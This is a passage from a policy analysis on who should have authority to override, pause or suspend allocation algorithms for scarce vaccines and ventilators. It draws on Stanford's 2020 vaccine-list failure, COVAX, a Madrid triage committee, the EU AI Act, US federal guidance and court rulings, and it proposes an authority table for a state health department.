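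Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not noticed that almost none of them would be in the first 5,000. A quick trial would have revealed this. In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020), Andrew Beam of Harvard suggested a trial in which staff would enter their job, age and level of training to see who ranked highest.

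The residents' council wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday, December 17, the day before vaccinations began. The council said that, as it understood the matter, leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before releasing it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known about an error in the algorithm beforehand. He said the mistake was that lists "intended for review" had gone out and people had taken them as final, and that the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning.

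More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday, according to the student newspaper. A manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". Stanford apologised and took "complete responsibility for the errors in the execution" of its plan. Obermeyer thought people should not blame an algorithm they had designed themselves as if it had a mind of its own.

Stanford began correcting the allocation before it had a plan for doing so. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, emailed colleagues on the vaccine list and asked each to bring a resident who saw patients "to get the vaccine in your place". On Friday evening the hospital gave out vaccines first come, first served until that day's doses ran out, and one resident queued for 90 minutes. Stanford then dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By Monday night it had vaccinated nearly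 4,000 staff who worked with patients, including more than 600 residents and fellows.

The revised plan still considered age and existing illnesses but gave more weight to the workplace. It sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency, intensive care and COVID-19 units at the top. Division chiefs, associate chairs and education leaders decided, according to Leonard, that faculty members with early places in line would wait until all the front-line trainees had their doses. A new Vaccine Governance Committee oversaw the plan, and a dashboard showed its daily progress. Hospital leaders also promised residents a voice in hospital committees.

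### Who could have stopped it

If the residents' account is right, somebody considered correcting the list and chose to let it go out. If Sehgal's is complete, a draft went out before the review it needed. Both accounts suggest a gap in oversight at the moment of release, and reporters for The Stanford Daily, ProPublica and the San Francisco Chronicle did not identify anyone whose job was to approve the list or hold it back. Hospital leaders had the power to change it, since they did so within days. It is unknown whether any of them had instructions to check it first.

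The people most likely to spot the problem had no power to override the algorithm. Angela Primbas, a resident, said that residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision. Hawn, who ran a department, could only ask her colleagues to give up their places.

If the residents are right about Tuesday, lack of time is a poor excuse. Leaders would have had about three days before the first injections, and the hospital later vaccinated those 4,000 people under improvised rules in roughly the same time.

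Two other Californian health systems had put groups of people in charge. At UCSF Medical Center, doctors, administrators and specialists in ethics and equity were responsible for the result, and they gave everyone working in the riskiest areas the same priority, including cleaners. Just over half of UCSF's first 896 recipients were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente's leaders never considered using an algorithm. This comparison doesn't prove that committees allocate better than formulas, because UCSF's group had also chosen a different goal from Stanford's. Either method could have produced a list like UCSF's by putting exposure first, or repeated Stanford's mistake by putting age first.

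### Five possible holders

An institution can let the treating clinician, a triage officer, a committee, the head of a health agency or an elected official override the algorithm, and each choice has a different weakness.

| Holder | Information | Speed | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Knows one patient well and the competing patients hardly at all | Minutes | Strong, because of the duty to that patient | To the patient, the hospital and the profession |
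| Triage officer | Sees all the candidates, mostly through their records | Minutes | Weaker, though colleagues may lobby | One named person answers to the hospital |
| Committee | Combines several specialties but depends on what staff submit | Hours or a day | Members with a conflict can step out | Shared, so it needs a written record |
| Agency head | Sees supply and need across the state, with little detail on patients | Hours or days | Often owes the job to a politician | To the governor, legislature and courts |
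| Elected official | Knows public priorities and has the least clinical detail | Hours, if advisers are ready | Voters, donors and allies all have claims | To voters, often long afterwards |

Who should be allowed to override an algorithm depends on the kind of override. Finding a mistyped blood result takes speed and access to the record, and a governor has no advantage in either. Deciding whether teachers or the elderly should come first takes a public mandate, which a triage officer lacks. But elections are an imprecise check on single decisions, as the bail judges' behaviour before elections showed, so elected officials are best placed to influence rules that apply to everyone.

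### Why triage plans separate the officer from the clinician

A doctor is supposed to do the best she can for the patient in front of her. Rationing requires somebody to compare that patient with others and sometimes refuse treatment that would help. If the same doctor does both jobs, she has to act against her patient's interests or favour him over people she has never met. Doctors on different wards may also apply the same criteria differently, so that a patient's chances depend on who admitted him.

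Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues (2022), in *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support during the COVID-19*, add that an independent group relieves the treating clinicians of some of the heavy emotional burden of refusing life support to patients who might benefit. They also argue that clinicians find a refusal easier to understand when independent colleagues make the decision using criteria set in advance.

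An officer who is separate from the treating clinician lacks the bedside knowledge that makes some overrides worthwhile. The clinician should supply facts and ask for exceptions, and the officer should decide. The officer also needs access to the underlying records, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County had, to check what the clinician tells her.

### A triage committee in Madrid

Herreros and colleagues studied the committee their own hospital, in Alcorcón near Madrid, ran from March 19 to April 14, 2020. Spain had no national or regional triage guidelines when its hospitals began to run short of life support, so each hospital had to write its own.

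Every day, the hospital's COVID-19 team sent the committee a list of patients who might need life support. At noon the members worked out what equipment was available and what they could free by transferring patients elsewhere. They then considered each listed patient's life expectancy, other illnesses, ability to manage daily life and chance of recovery, and in extreme cases they used age to choose between similar patients. They recorded the decisions in a log and told the ward doctors and intensive care specialists. Many of the patients were still stable when the committee decided, so their doctors knew in advance what to do if they got worse.

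A typical meeting had five doctors, drawn from intensive care, anaesthesia, the COVID-19 team and the hospital's ethics committee. They discussed about nine patients and usually approved three. Over 19 meetings they assessed 181 patients:

| | Approved for life support | Not approved at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 106 |
| Average age | 66 | 73 |
| Received life support | 22 | 2 |
| Died within a month | 14.9% | 22.4% |

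The committee was only advisory, but Herreros and colleagues conclude that clinicians almost always respected its decisions. The figures support this only weakly. Most of the approved patients never received life support, probably because they did not need it, and the study does not give the number of unapproved patients who deteriorated enough to need it. If only a few did, two exceptions would be a large share of them. The death rates cannot show whether the committee chose well, because the patients it approved were younger and had fewer other illnesses.

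The study shows that a hospital in crisis can run such a committee daily and keep a log. It does not settle whether the committee's decisions should bind clinicians, or whether the treating doctors should take part. Patients and their relatives had almost no say, which Herreros and colleagues regard as one of the main problems. They suggest asking people with serious heart or lung disease about their wishes before an emergency.

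### COVAX: one body proposes, another validates

COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had one group draft each allocation and others approve it. WHO ran the scheme with Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which finances vaccine development. WHO set the principle that every country should be offered enough doses for 20% of its population before any country got more. A Joint Allocation Taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff used an algorithm to calculate each country's doses from this principle. An Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group then had to validate the proposal, and WHO's deputy director-general signed it off.

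The group had 12 members, who served in a personal capacity. Its terms of reference, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021), let it ask the taskforce for clarification, discuss adjustments, validate proposals, and document its reasons and any changes. They did not give it the power to draw up its own allocation.

In the first full round, the taskforce proposed dividing 237 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine among 142 participants. All 12 members of the group met on February 22 and 23, 2021, and agreed. Gavi's *Allocation Round 5* (2021) describes a faster decision, in which the group received a proposal for 72 million Pfizer doses on July 6 and approved it on July 8. Later that month it approved 100 million doses of two Chinese vaccines, according to Gavi's *Allocation Round 6* (2021). The published summaries of all three rounds record consensus and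 "no divergent views", and none mentions the group changing a proposal.

There is reason to doubt that the members always had a real chance to object, though the proposals may also have been good, or the members may have settled their objections in discussion. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation for Gavi's board, found that doses often became available at such short notice that there was not always time to run the algorithm and have the group review the results. The taskforce struggled to explain its actions to the group because the considerations were so complex and the meetings so short. Many outsiders thought the algorithm too hard to understand, and some called the process a "black box". In the first phase of allocation alone, COVAX held 14 rounds, no two alike, and made 13 "administrative adjustments".

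Some adjustments were easy to justify once explained. *COVAX allocates 17M AstraZeneca vaccine doses, but details are hazy* (Ravelo, 2021) reports that Zambia had received 228,000 doses in April but was allocated only 120,000 for second injections in July. A Gavi spokesperson told Ravelo that France had donated the other 108,000.

The group did publicly back the largest change to the rule. In the first six rounds, COVAX allocated almost 500 million doses broadly in proportion to population, without counting vaccine that countries had bought elsewhere. It allocated Britain 270,000 doses in the third round, for delivery between April and June 2021, although about 20% of the British population had received a first dose by February. For October, COVAX for the first time sent doses only to the countries with the lowest coverage (Guarascio, 2021). In WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19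 Vaccine Access* (2021), the group supported this approach and asked for it to continue.

It is hard to know how much the group's support mattered. Cooper and colleagues describe tension between Gavi and WHO over whether to count outside supplies, partly because COVAX had legal obligations to its participants, and some of their interviewees thought the change should have come sooner. Six rounds of validation had not corrected the problem, because an allocation could follow the rule and still send doses to countries that already had plenty. So a body that checks individual allocations also needs a way to challenge the rule.

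### What the independent group could not control

By December 2021 the group had validated only 730 million of the roughly 8 billion doses that countries had administered, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021). Rich countries had bought most of their vaccine directly from manufacturers. By August 2020 the United States had funding deals that entitled it to 800 million doses, and Britain ordered more than five doses per person. India halted vaccine exports in April 2021, when COVAX was relying on one Indian manufacturer for 64% of the doses in its first three rounds.

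Donors also decided where some of COVAX's own doses would go. About 60 million of the 72 million Pfizer doses in the fifth round had to go to lower-income participants and six other members of the African Union. That condition probably made the allocation fairer, but it took the choice away from the group. Other donors reserved doses for particular countries, and the group asked them to reduce or remove such conditions.

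When supply improved in 2022, the group moved from validating allocations to quarterly reviews and advice, according to WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)*. WHO and its partners used an independent committee again for mpox vaccine in 2024. The committee assessed each country's use of vaccine, and the partners allocated 2.3 million doses to 15 countries in seven rounds. The network behind this effort still has no binding authority over its partners, according to *The WHO interim Medical Countermeasures Network for public health emergencies* (Nguyen, Akande and colleagues, 2026). A state health department has the same problem if hospitals can buy their own supplies, so its plan should list the decisions it cannot make.

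### An authority table for a state health department

Suppose a state health department uses two algorithms. A formula divides vaccine among counties each week, and a score ranks hospital patients for ventilators under crisis standards of care. The state health officer heads the department. An allocation director manages shipments, a data officer runs the formula, and a nine-member allocation committee includes clinicians, county officials and community representatives. Each hospital has a triage committee and an on-duty triage officer. A five-member review panel from outside the department examines decisions afterwards.

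| Override | May request | Decides | May veto | Reviews | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a wrong input | Anyone who sees the error | Triage officer for a patient, data officer for a shipment | Nobody | Triage or allocation committee, next day | When the source record is right |
| Exception for one patient | Treating clinician, patient or family | Triage committee, or the triage officer between meetings | Nobody | Review panel, monthly | At the patient's next reassessment |
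| Exception for one site or shipment | The site or its county health officer | Allocation director | State health officer | Allocation committee, weekly | After that shipment |
| Rule change | Anyone, including the governor and the review panel | State health officer, on the allocation committee's published advice | Governor, for the whole change only | Review panel, after 30 days | After 60 days unless renewed |
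| Pause before or during use | Anyone | Any triage officer (own hospital), the data officer or the allocation director | State health officer | Allocation committee, within 24 hours | After 24 hours |
| Suspension | Anyone who may order a pause | State health officer | Allocation committee, by a two-thirds vote | Review panel, weekly | After 14 days unless renewed |

The deadlines and majorities are judgements, since no study has compared versions of such a table. State law may reserve some of these powers for particular officials, in which case the department would have to adjust the table.

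Corrections have the fewest barriers because someone else can check the facts behind them. The treating clinician reports the error, and the triage officer checks the laboratory record before changing the score. This takes minutes and stops clinicians from quietly improving their own patients' rank, so no outside veto is needed.

If the triage committee can meet in time, it decides whether to grant a patient exception. The Alcorcón committee met once a day, and a patient who deteriorates at midnight cannot wait until noon, so the triage officer must be able to act alone. The state health officer and the governor have no veto because they know least about the patient and would attract requests from well-connected families. The exception lasts until staff reassess the patient. If it ended at a fixed hour, someone could lose a ventilator because of missed paperwork.

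The allocation director handles shipments because a problem such as a failed freezer must be dealt with that day. But moving doses takes them from other counties, so the state health officer can block the move, and the committee sees every exception each week. Repeated exceptions for the same reason suggest that the formula needs changing.

The governor's only formal power is over rule changes, where public values matter most. She can propose or reject a change, but she cannot edit one to favour a county. Before the state health officer decides, the committee publishes the expected doses for every county under the old and new rules. The review panel can also request a change, and the state health officer has to answer in writing. COVAX's independent group had no such right under its published terms. A change expires after 60 days unless someone renews it, and the previous rule returns, so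 a measure for one wave of infection does not become permanent because nobody revisited it.

The pause is meant for cases like Stanford's. Each week the data officer tests the new list with a few invented claimants, checks how many doses each main group would get, and signs the list before release. If front-line staff or whole counties have almost disappeared from it, she can hold the list without asking permission. A mistaken pause delays the list by a day at most. Neither the governor nor the manager who designed the formula can lift the pause.

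The head of the department must approve a suspension of the algorithm because it affects everyone and may last for weeks. The committee can overrule the suspension if the substitute method would do more harm than the algorithm. The department names the substitute methods in advance to avoid a queue like the one at Stanford. For vaccine, counties receive the same shares as in the last week when the allocation was sound. For ventilators, triage committees rank patients by published clinical criteria and draw lots to break ties.

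Absences are likely in an epidemic, so every decision-maker has a deputy and every committee has a minimum attendance:

| Decision-maker | Deputy | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Triage officer or data officer | Next name on a published rota | None, but a second person confirms each correction |
| Hospital triage committee (5 members) | A named alternate for each seat | 3, including an intensive care doctor and an ethics member |
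| Allocation director | Deputy director | None |
| Allocation committee (9 members) | A named alternate for each seat | 5, including a community representative |
| State health officer | Chief medical officer, then a third named official | None |
| Review panel (5 members) | A named alternate for each seat | 3 |

The table's quorum requires particular kinds of member, so that three intensive care doctors cannot decide alone, but it does not require every member to attend. Gavi's terms of reference for the COVAX Consensus Group, which could meet when other bodies failed to agree, were stricter. They required every voting member to be present and at least two business days' notice. Under such a rule, one sick member could block a decision, and two days is too long for a hospital that is short of ventilators.

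The conflict-of-interest rule follows CEPI's (2023) rule for its Joint Coordination Group. Members declare new conflicts before each meeting, and anyone with a conflict over an issue leaves the discussion. A triage officer hands over any case involving a relative or a patient she has treated, and a committee member leaves when the shipment concerns his employer. His alternate takes the seat so that the committee keeps its quorum.

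Excluding people with a stake in the decision does not work when a rule affects everybody. Every member of a state committee lives in some county, and when a hospital divides vaccine among its own staff, nearly everyone who could decide is also waiting for a dose. Here the department relies on a mixed membership and published projections. It also requires senior managers who do not see patients to wait until front-line staff have had their doses. After the protest, Stanford's chief executives said they would wait in the same way.

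## What the law says about who decides

An authority table like the one for the state health department works only where the law leaves open who decides. Some laws require an institution to give someone the power to override an algorithm. Others give a minister or governor power over expert advice, whether or not the institution's plan mentions it. Few of these laws were written with rationing in mind, and the rules written for AI would not cover most of the algorithms that hospitals and governments used during COVID-19.

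### Five abilities an overseer must have

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 sets out how people must be able to oversee them. It is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 27, 2026, lists five things that the system must enable its overseer to do:

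| Ability | Operative words | Example for a triage nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | She knows the model has seen few patients with the new disease |
| Resist automation bias | "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output | Her training includes cases where the model was wrong |
| Interpret | "correctly interpret" the output | She knows whether a score refers to death or to admission |
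| Override | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | She assigns a different level |
| Stop | "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | She halts the tool and the department triages by hand |

The fourth ability applies "in any particular situation", which seems to rule out a tool whose output nobody can refuse. But the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a given tool needs less oversight. The article also omits most of what an override procedure needs, including who the overseer should be, which grounds justify an override, and whether a second person must sign off. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so a hospital could let one person reject a ranking for the last ventilator.

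The second ability is the weakest protection because it requires only awareness. If Green is right that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them, a nurse may understand automation bias and still accept a wrong score at the end of a long shift.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, here the hospital or agency using the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters most for overrides. A hospital that named a nurse as overseer and then disciplined her whenever she departed from the model would struggle to show that she had that authority.

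The hospital may still choose who oversees the algorithm. Article 26 preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so it could let a triage officer, rather than the treating doctors, override the algorithm. It can probably also require a second opinion before a downgrade, if the two people together can reject the output in time. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not yet apply.

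The deployer has less freedom over suspension. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". A hospital therefore cannot plan to keep a dangerous tool running until a minister agrees to stop it. The Act does not provide a substitute method, so the hospital has to choose one.

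### Which allocation algorithms the Act covers

A system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions. Point 5(d) of the annex covers the sorting of emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and other emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read literally, the point refers to dispatching triage systems, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the phrase but give a clearer example of a high-risk system: software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment.

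A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The draft EU guidelines class a call-centre tool as high-risk even though the call-taker decides whom to help first. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that high-risk systems must have human oversight, and that adding it does not make them low-risk.

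Vaccine allocation is harder to classify. Point 5(a), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether "natural persons" are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. In the European Commission's draft examples, a system that shares out limited home-care hours among eligible people is high-risk, but a tool that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. By this reasoning, point 5(a) would cover a health ministry's model that ranked individuals for scarce vaccine, but probably not one that divided doses among regions, because it would not assess individuals.

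Many allocation algorithms would fall outside the Act because, under Recital 12, "AI system" should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Stanford's vaccine formula, the Tiberius formula and a set of SOFA cut-offs all fit that description. Even if the Act had applied in California in 2020, it would probably not have required Stanford to give anyone a stop button.

### When the European duties begin

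These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

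A triage tool could fall on either side of this line. The more it assesses the individual patient's condition, the more likely it is to be a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both routes to such a tool, so the earlier date could apply. The draft itself is less clear, because it applies Annex III where the product route "is not applicable", which suggests that only one route applies. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), and will not bind the courts.

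If a tool is already in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a triage model in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14. Hospitals buying such tools now could write the five abilities into the contract, rather than risk discovering in an epidemic that the software cannot record a different decision.

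### American federal agencies and their waivers

The nearest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds federal executive agencies, but not state health departments or private hospitals using AI on their own account. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, health and safety or access to critical government services. In healthcare, it presumes that AI is high-impact when used for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, or for allocating care in public insurance.

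As in Europe, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person makes the final decision. The memorandum covers even the simplest systems, such as a two-variable model fitted to patient records, but excludes those "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as a long formula that officials wrote by hand. The federal formula for dividing COVID-19 vaccine would have been excluded, even though it determined how many doses each state received.

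For high-impact uses, agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Unlike Article 14, the memorandum does not list the abilities that human overseers need, and each agency decides what is "suitable". Agencies must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable". They must also give affected people access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". This goes further than Articles 14 and 26, which give patients no appeal, but it does not specify who hears the appeal or how soon, and a review that takes a week would not help a patient who needs a ventilator tonight. The right belongs to individuals, so a county that received too few doses could not rely on it.

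An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular application after finding in writing that complying would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground would often be easy to argue in a pandemic. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and, in most cases, publish a summary with the justification.

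Agencies can get around the requirements in two other ways. An official can document that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, or the Chief AI Officer can certify a pilot "of limited scale and duration", which then has to follow the minimum practices only where practicable. New software in an emergency is quite likely to start as a pilot.

The person who decides whether patients get a human review may be a technology official. The memorandum requires Chief AI Officers to have significant expertise in AI but does not require any in medicine. They must coordinate with "other relevant officials" but do not need anyone's consent. An agency that allocates care could add medical oversight by requiring its chief medical officer to sign any waiver of review or appeal.

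Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices, and they must stop using any that does not. OMB was still using the definition of high-impact AI that month, when its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to report each high-impact use individually. A later administration could replace the memorandum as easily as the current one replaced the 2024 version.

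### When politicians may reject expert advice

An American rule and an English rule differ on what a health minister may do with technical advice. Both concern expert committees, not algorithms. They are still relevant because a committee often writes the priorities that an algorithm applies, and because a state that sets up an allocation committee has to decide how binding its advice will be.

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts who grade services such as cancer screening. Since 2010, most American health insurers have had to cover any service it grades A or B, at no cost to the patient. Federal law requires the panel and its advice to be independent and, "to the extent practicable", free of political pressure.

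Braidwood Management, a Texas company that objected to some of this coverage, argued that officials this powerful had to be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the health secretary could appoint these officials because he already supervised them. The ruling preserved the coverage system, but by establishing how much control the secretary has over them.

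The secretary's control comes from two powers. He can remove members at will, and he can review a recommendation and block it during the interval, at least a year, before insurers have to follow it. The opinion describes how he could combine these powers by asking the members to reconsider, replacing those who refuse, and putting the same request to the new panel. He has no direct power to order an A or B grade, but he may not need it because he can choose the whole panel.

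Braidwood argued that members could not be "independent" if the secretary could dismiss them. The majority read the word mainly as a warning against undue influence from the members' own universities, hospitals and professional associations. To limit dismissal, Congress has to use "very clear and explicit language", as it did for certain research ethics boards, whose members can lose their posts only for neglect, malfeasance or other good cause. The three dissenters thought the Task Force was not part of the Public Health Service, so the secretary's general authority over that service did not cover it.

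Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has used the removal power. Gleeson (2026), in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*, reports that Kennedy dismissed the panel's two vice chairs nearly four months before he named the eight new members in September 2026.

The case is more closely connected to vaccine priorities through the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommended who should get COVID-19 vaccine first. The committee's recommendations on insurance coverage take effect only after the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) argues that the ruling's reasoning should extend to this committee, so that the secretary would not have to review each recommendation personally.

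England's Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 restrict the health secretary, who must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that the National Health Service carries out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), an expert panel. The duty applies only if the recommendation responds to a question the secretary referred to the committee, concerns a national vaccination programme, comes from the full committee and is based on an assessment showing that the programme is cost-effective. It does not cover travel or occupational vaccines.

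| | US Task Force | England's JCVI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The Task Force | The minister, if the answer is to bind |
| Can the minister reject a "yes"? | Yes, before it takes effect | No, if the conditions are met and it is practicable |
| Can the minister act after a "no"? | Cannot order a binding grade directly | Yes, the duty covers only recommendations to act |

The English minister thus decides what to ask the JCVI and may then have to follow its recommendation, but he can still go ahead if it declines to recommend a programme. In September 2021, the JCVI declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it judged the health benefit too small. Ministers then asked the chief medical officers to consider wider effects, including lost schooling, and went ahead with vaccination on their advice. The cost-effectiveness condition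 also limits the duty in emergencies, when a committee may have to recommend an order of priority before anyone has done the economic analysis.

The American ruling has a practical lesson for the model state plan, in which the allocation committee can overturn a suspension by a two-thirds vote. If the state health officer appoints the members and can dismiss them at will, she could replace those who voted against her. Calling the committee "independent" might not prevent this, so the law that creates it should give members fixed terms and list the grounds for removal, as far as the state's constitution allows. The English model suggests a different protection, which is to make the committee's advice binding on questions set in advance and leave everything else to the governor.

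### Which legislature may write triage rules

Germany's legal dispute over triage concerned decisions by doctors, not software. It was first about whether parliament had to regulate triage, and later about whether federal or state parliaments had the power to do so. When COVID-19 threatened to fill intensive care units, German hospitals had only professional guidelines to follow. A group of people with disabilities and serious illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might rank them last because of mistaken assumptions about their chances of survival.

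The court ruled for them on December 16, 2021. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the judges held that the legislature had breached it by doing nothing to protect disabled people if treatment had to be rationed. They let parliament choose the method, so it could set criteria for the decision or regulate the procedure, for example by requiring more than one doctor to decide.

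The federal parliament responded in late 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. When an infectious disease caused a shortage of intensive care, doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival. Two experienced intensive care specialists had to assess the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. If a patient had a disability or another illness, the doctors generally also had to consider the view of someone with expertise in that condition.

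Section 5c also prohibited taking treatment away from a patient who still needed and wanted it in order to give it to a newcomer with better chances. New York's guideline, which calls for reassessing each ventilator's allocation after a trial period, would have been unlawful in Germany on this point. Putting the rule into a hospital's software would not have made it lawful, and no triage officer could have granted an exception to the prohibition.

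Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the law, and on September 23, 2025 the court struck down its triage rules. It found that they restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to impose them. The constitution gives the federation authority over measures to combat infectious diseases. Section 5c dealt with the consequences of a disease rather than preventing or containing it, so it was a matter for Germany's 16 states.

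The ruling was about legislative competence. It did not find fault with the two-doctor procedure itself or rule out a similar procedure under state law. The duty to protect disabled patients remains, and now falls on the states. Until a state legislates, its hospitals must rely on general law and professional guidelines. Patients on either side of a state border may eventually face different procedures.

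The AI Act would apply alongside any such state law, because Article 26 leaves other national duties in place. A German state could therefore specify which doctors must agree before anyone overrides a triage model's ranking, but the Act would still require that the doctors be able to override it.

### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

American states also face a dispute with the federal government over their AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and tied some federal broadband money to its findings.

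The order does not determine who may override an allocation algorithm, and it cannot repeal a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to displace it. The order directs the President's advisers to draft legislation that would displace state laws, but they may not propose displacing otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or "State government procurement and use of AI".

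That last exception protects most of the model plan, since a state health department deciding who may override its own formula is regulating its own use. The exception appears only in the instructions for the draft legislation, though, and not in those for the task force. Rules for private institutions are more exposed. Since 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, to make the decision when a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary. A similar law on hospital triage could attract a federal challenge. A state could reduce that risk by writing a general rule, under which a named triage officer may depart from any ranking, whether it comes from a neural network or a sheet of paper. This would also cover the hand-written formulas that M-25-21 and the AI Act leave out. (Federal limits on the criteria themselves, such as race and disability, are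 a separate matter.)

### What an emergency declaration changes

A governor who declares an emergency may be able to set aside parts of the plan. According to Campbell and colleagues, governors in every US state and territory can use such declarations to reallocate funds or suspend laws and regulations that may impede the response. They say this is one reason decisions move from health experts to elected officials, who may be the only people with the legal power to act.

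The extent of the power depends on the state. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor suspend agency rules, regulatory statutes and statutes "prescribing the procedure for conduct of state business" if strict compliance would hinder the response. An authority table is such a procedure. If the department had adopted it as a regulation, a governor could suspend the committee's role and move a shipment the same day, provided she could show that strict compliance would hinder the response.

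Emergency powers can also support a legitimate override. In April 2020, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, authorized the state health department to move ventilators from hospitals that did not need them in the short term to those in urgent need. No single hospital had the authority to do this, and a hospital asked to give up its spare machines had good reason to refuse. The order let the department choose which machines to move and based the transfers on a stated test of need.

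An emergency declaration does not let a governor suspend federal law or the constitution, and courts can review whether she stayed within the emergency statute. Under Article 46 of the European AI Act, an authority may allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before the usual assessment is finished, for reasons that include protecting life and health. However, it must first conclude that the system meets the Act's design requirements, including those on human oversight. This is stricter than the approach in Washington, where a Chief AI Officer could waive the oversight requirement itself.

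A state that wants its division of powers to remain in force during a declared emergency has to write it into the emergency statute. The statute could allow a governor to suspend an allocation rule for everyone but not to choose individual patients or sites. It could also require any suspension to specify a replacement rule and expire after a fixed period. If these restrictions appear only in the health department's plan, the governor may be able to set them aside at will.

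## Showing that an allocation is inequitable and changing the rule

An official with the legal power to change an allocation rule still needs evidence that the rule is unfair to a group, and some idea of which change would help. That evidence can be misleading. In 2020, for example, American counties with large Black populations received more hospital relief money per resident than other counties, but less relative to their needs.

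A health department can work through six steps:

1. Compare how often each group receives the resource at the same level of need.
2. Check whether the score predicts outcomes equally well for each group.
3. Find the cause of any difference.
4. Choose a lawful remedy that acts on that cause.
5. Test the new rule on past data.
6. Publish it, with a date for reviewing it.

### Why exceptions rarely fix a group's disadvantage

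Suppose a department has 400 courses of an antiviral drug for 2,000 eligible people, 1,500 in group A and 500 in group B. It ranks everyone by a risk score, and 340 courses go to A and 60 to B. That covers 22.7% of A and 12% of B. If the two groups need the drug equally, B should have received about 100 courses, 40 more than it did.

If the department left the score alone and provided those 40 courses through exceptions, a triage officer would have no principled reason to grant one request and refuse the next. In B, 440 people went without a course, and an error in the group's average does not show which of their scores were wrong. The courses would probably go to patients whose doctors asked. Each exception would also take a course from somebody in A, who would never learn that the department had in effect changed the rule.

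A rule change applies openly to all 500 people, but exceptions and corrections are better when the problem has a local cause. If B's rate is low because one clinic entered its blood results in the wrong units, the department should fix those records without changing how the score is calculated.

### Comparing groups at the same level of need

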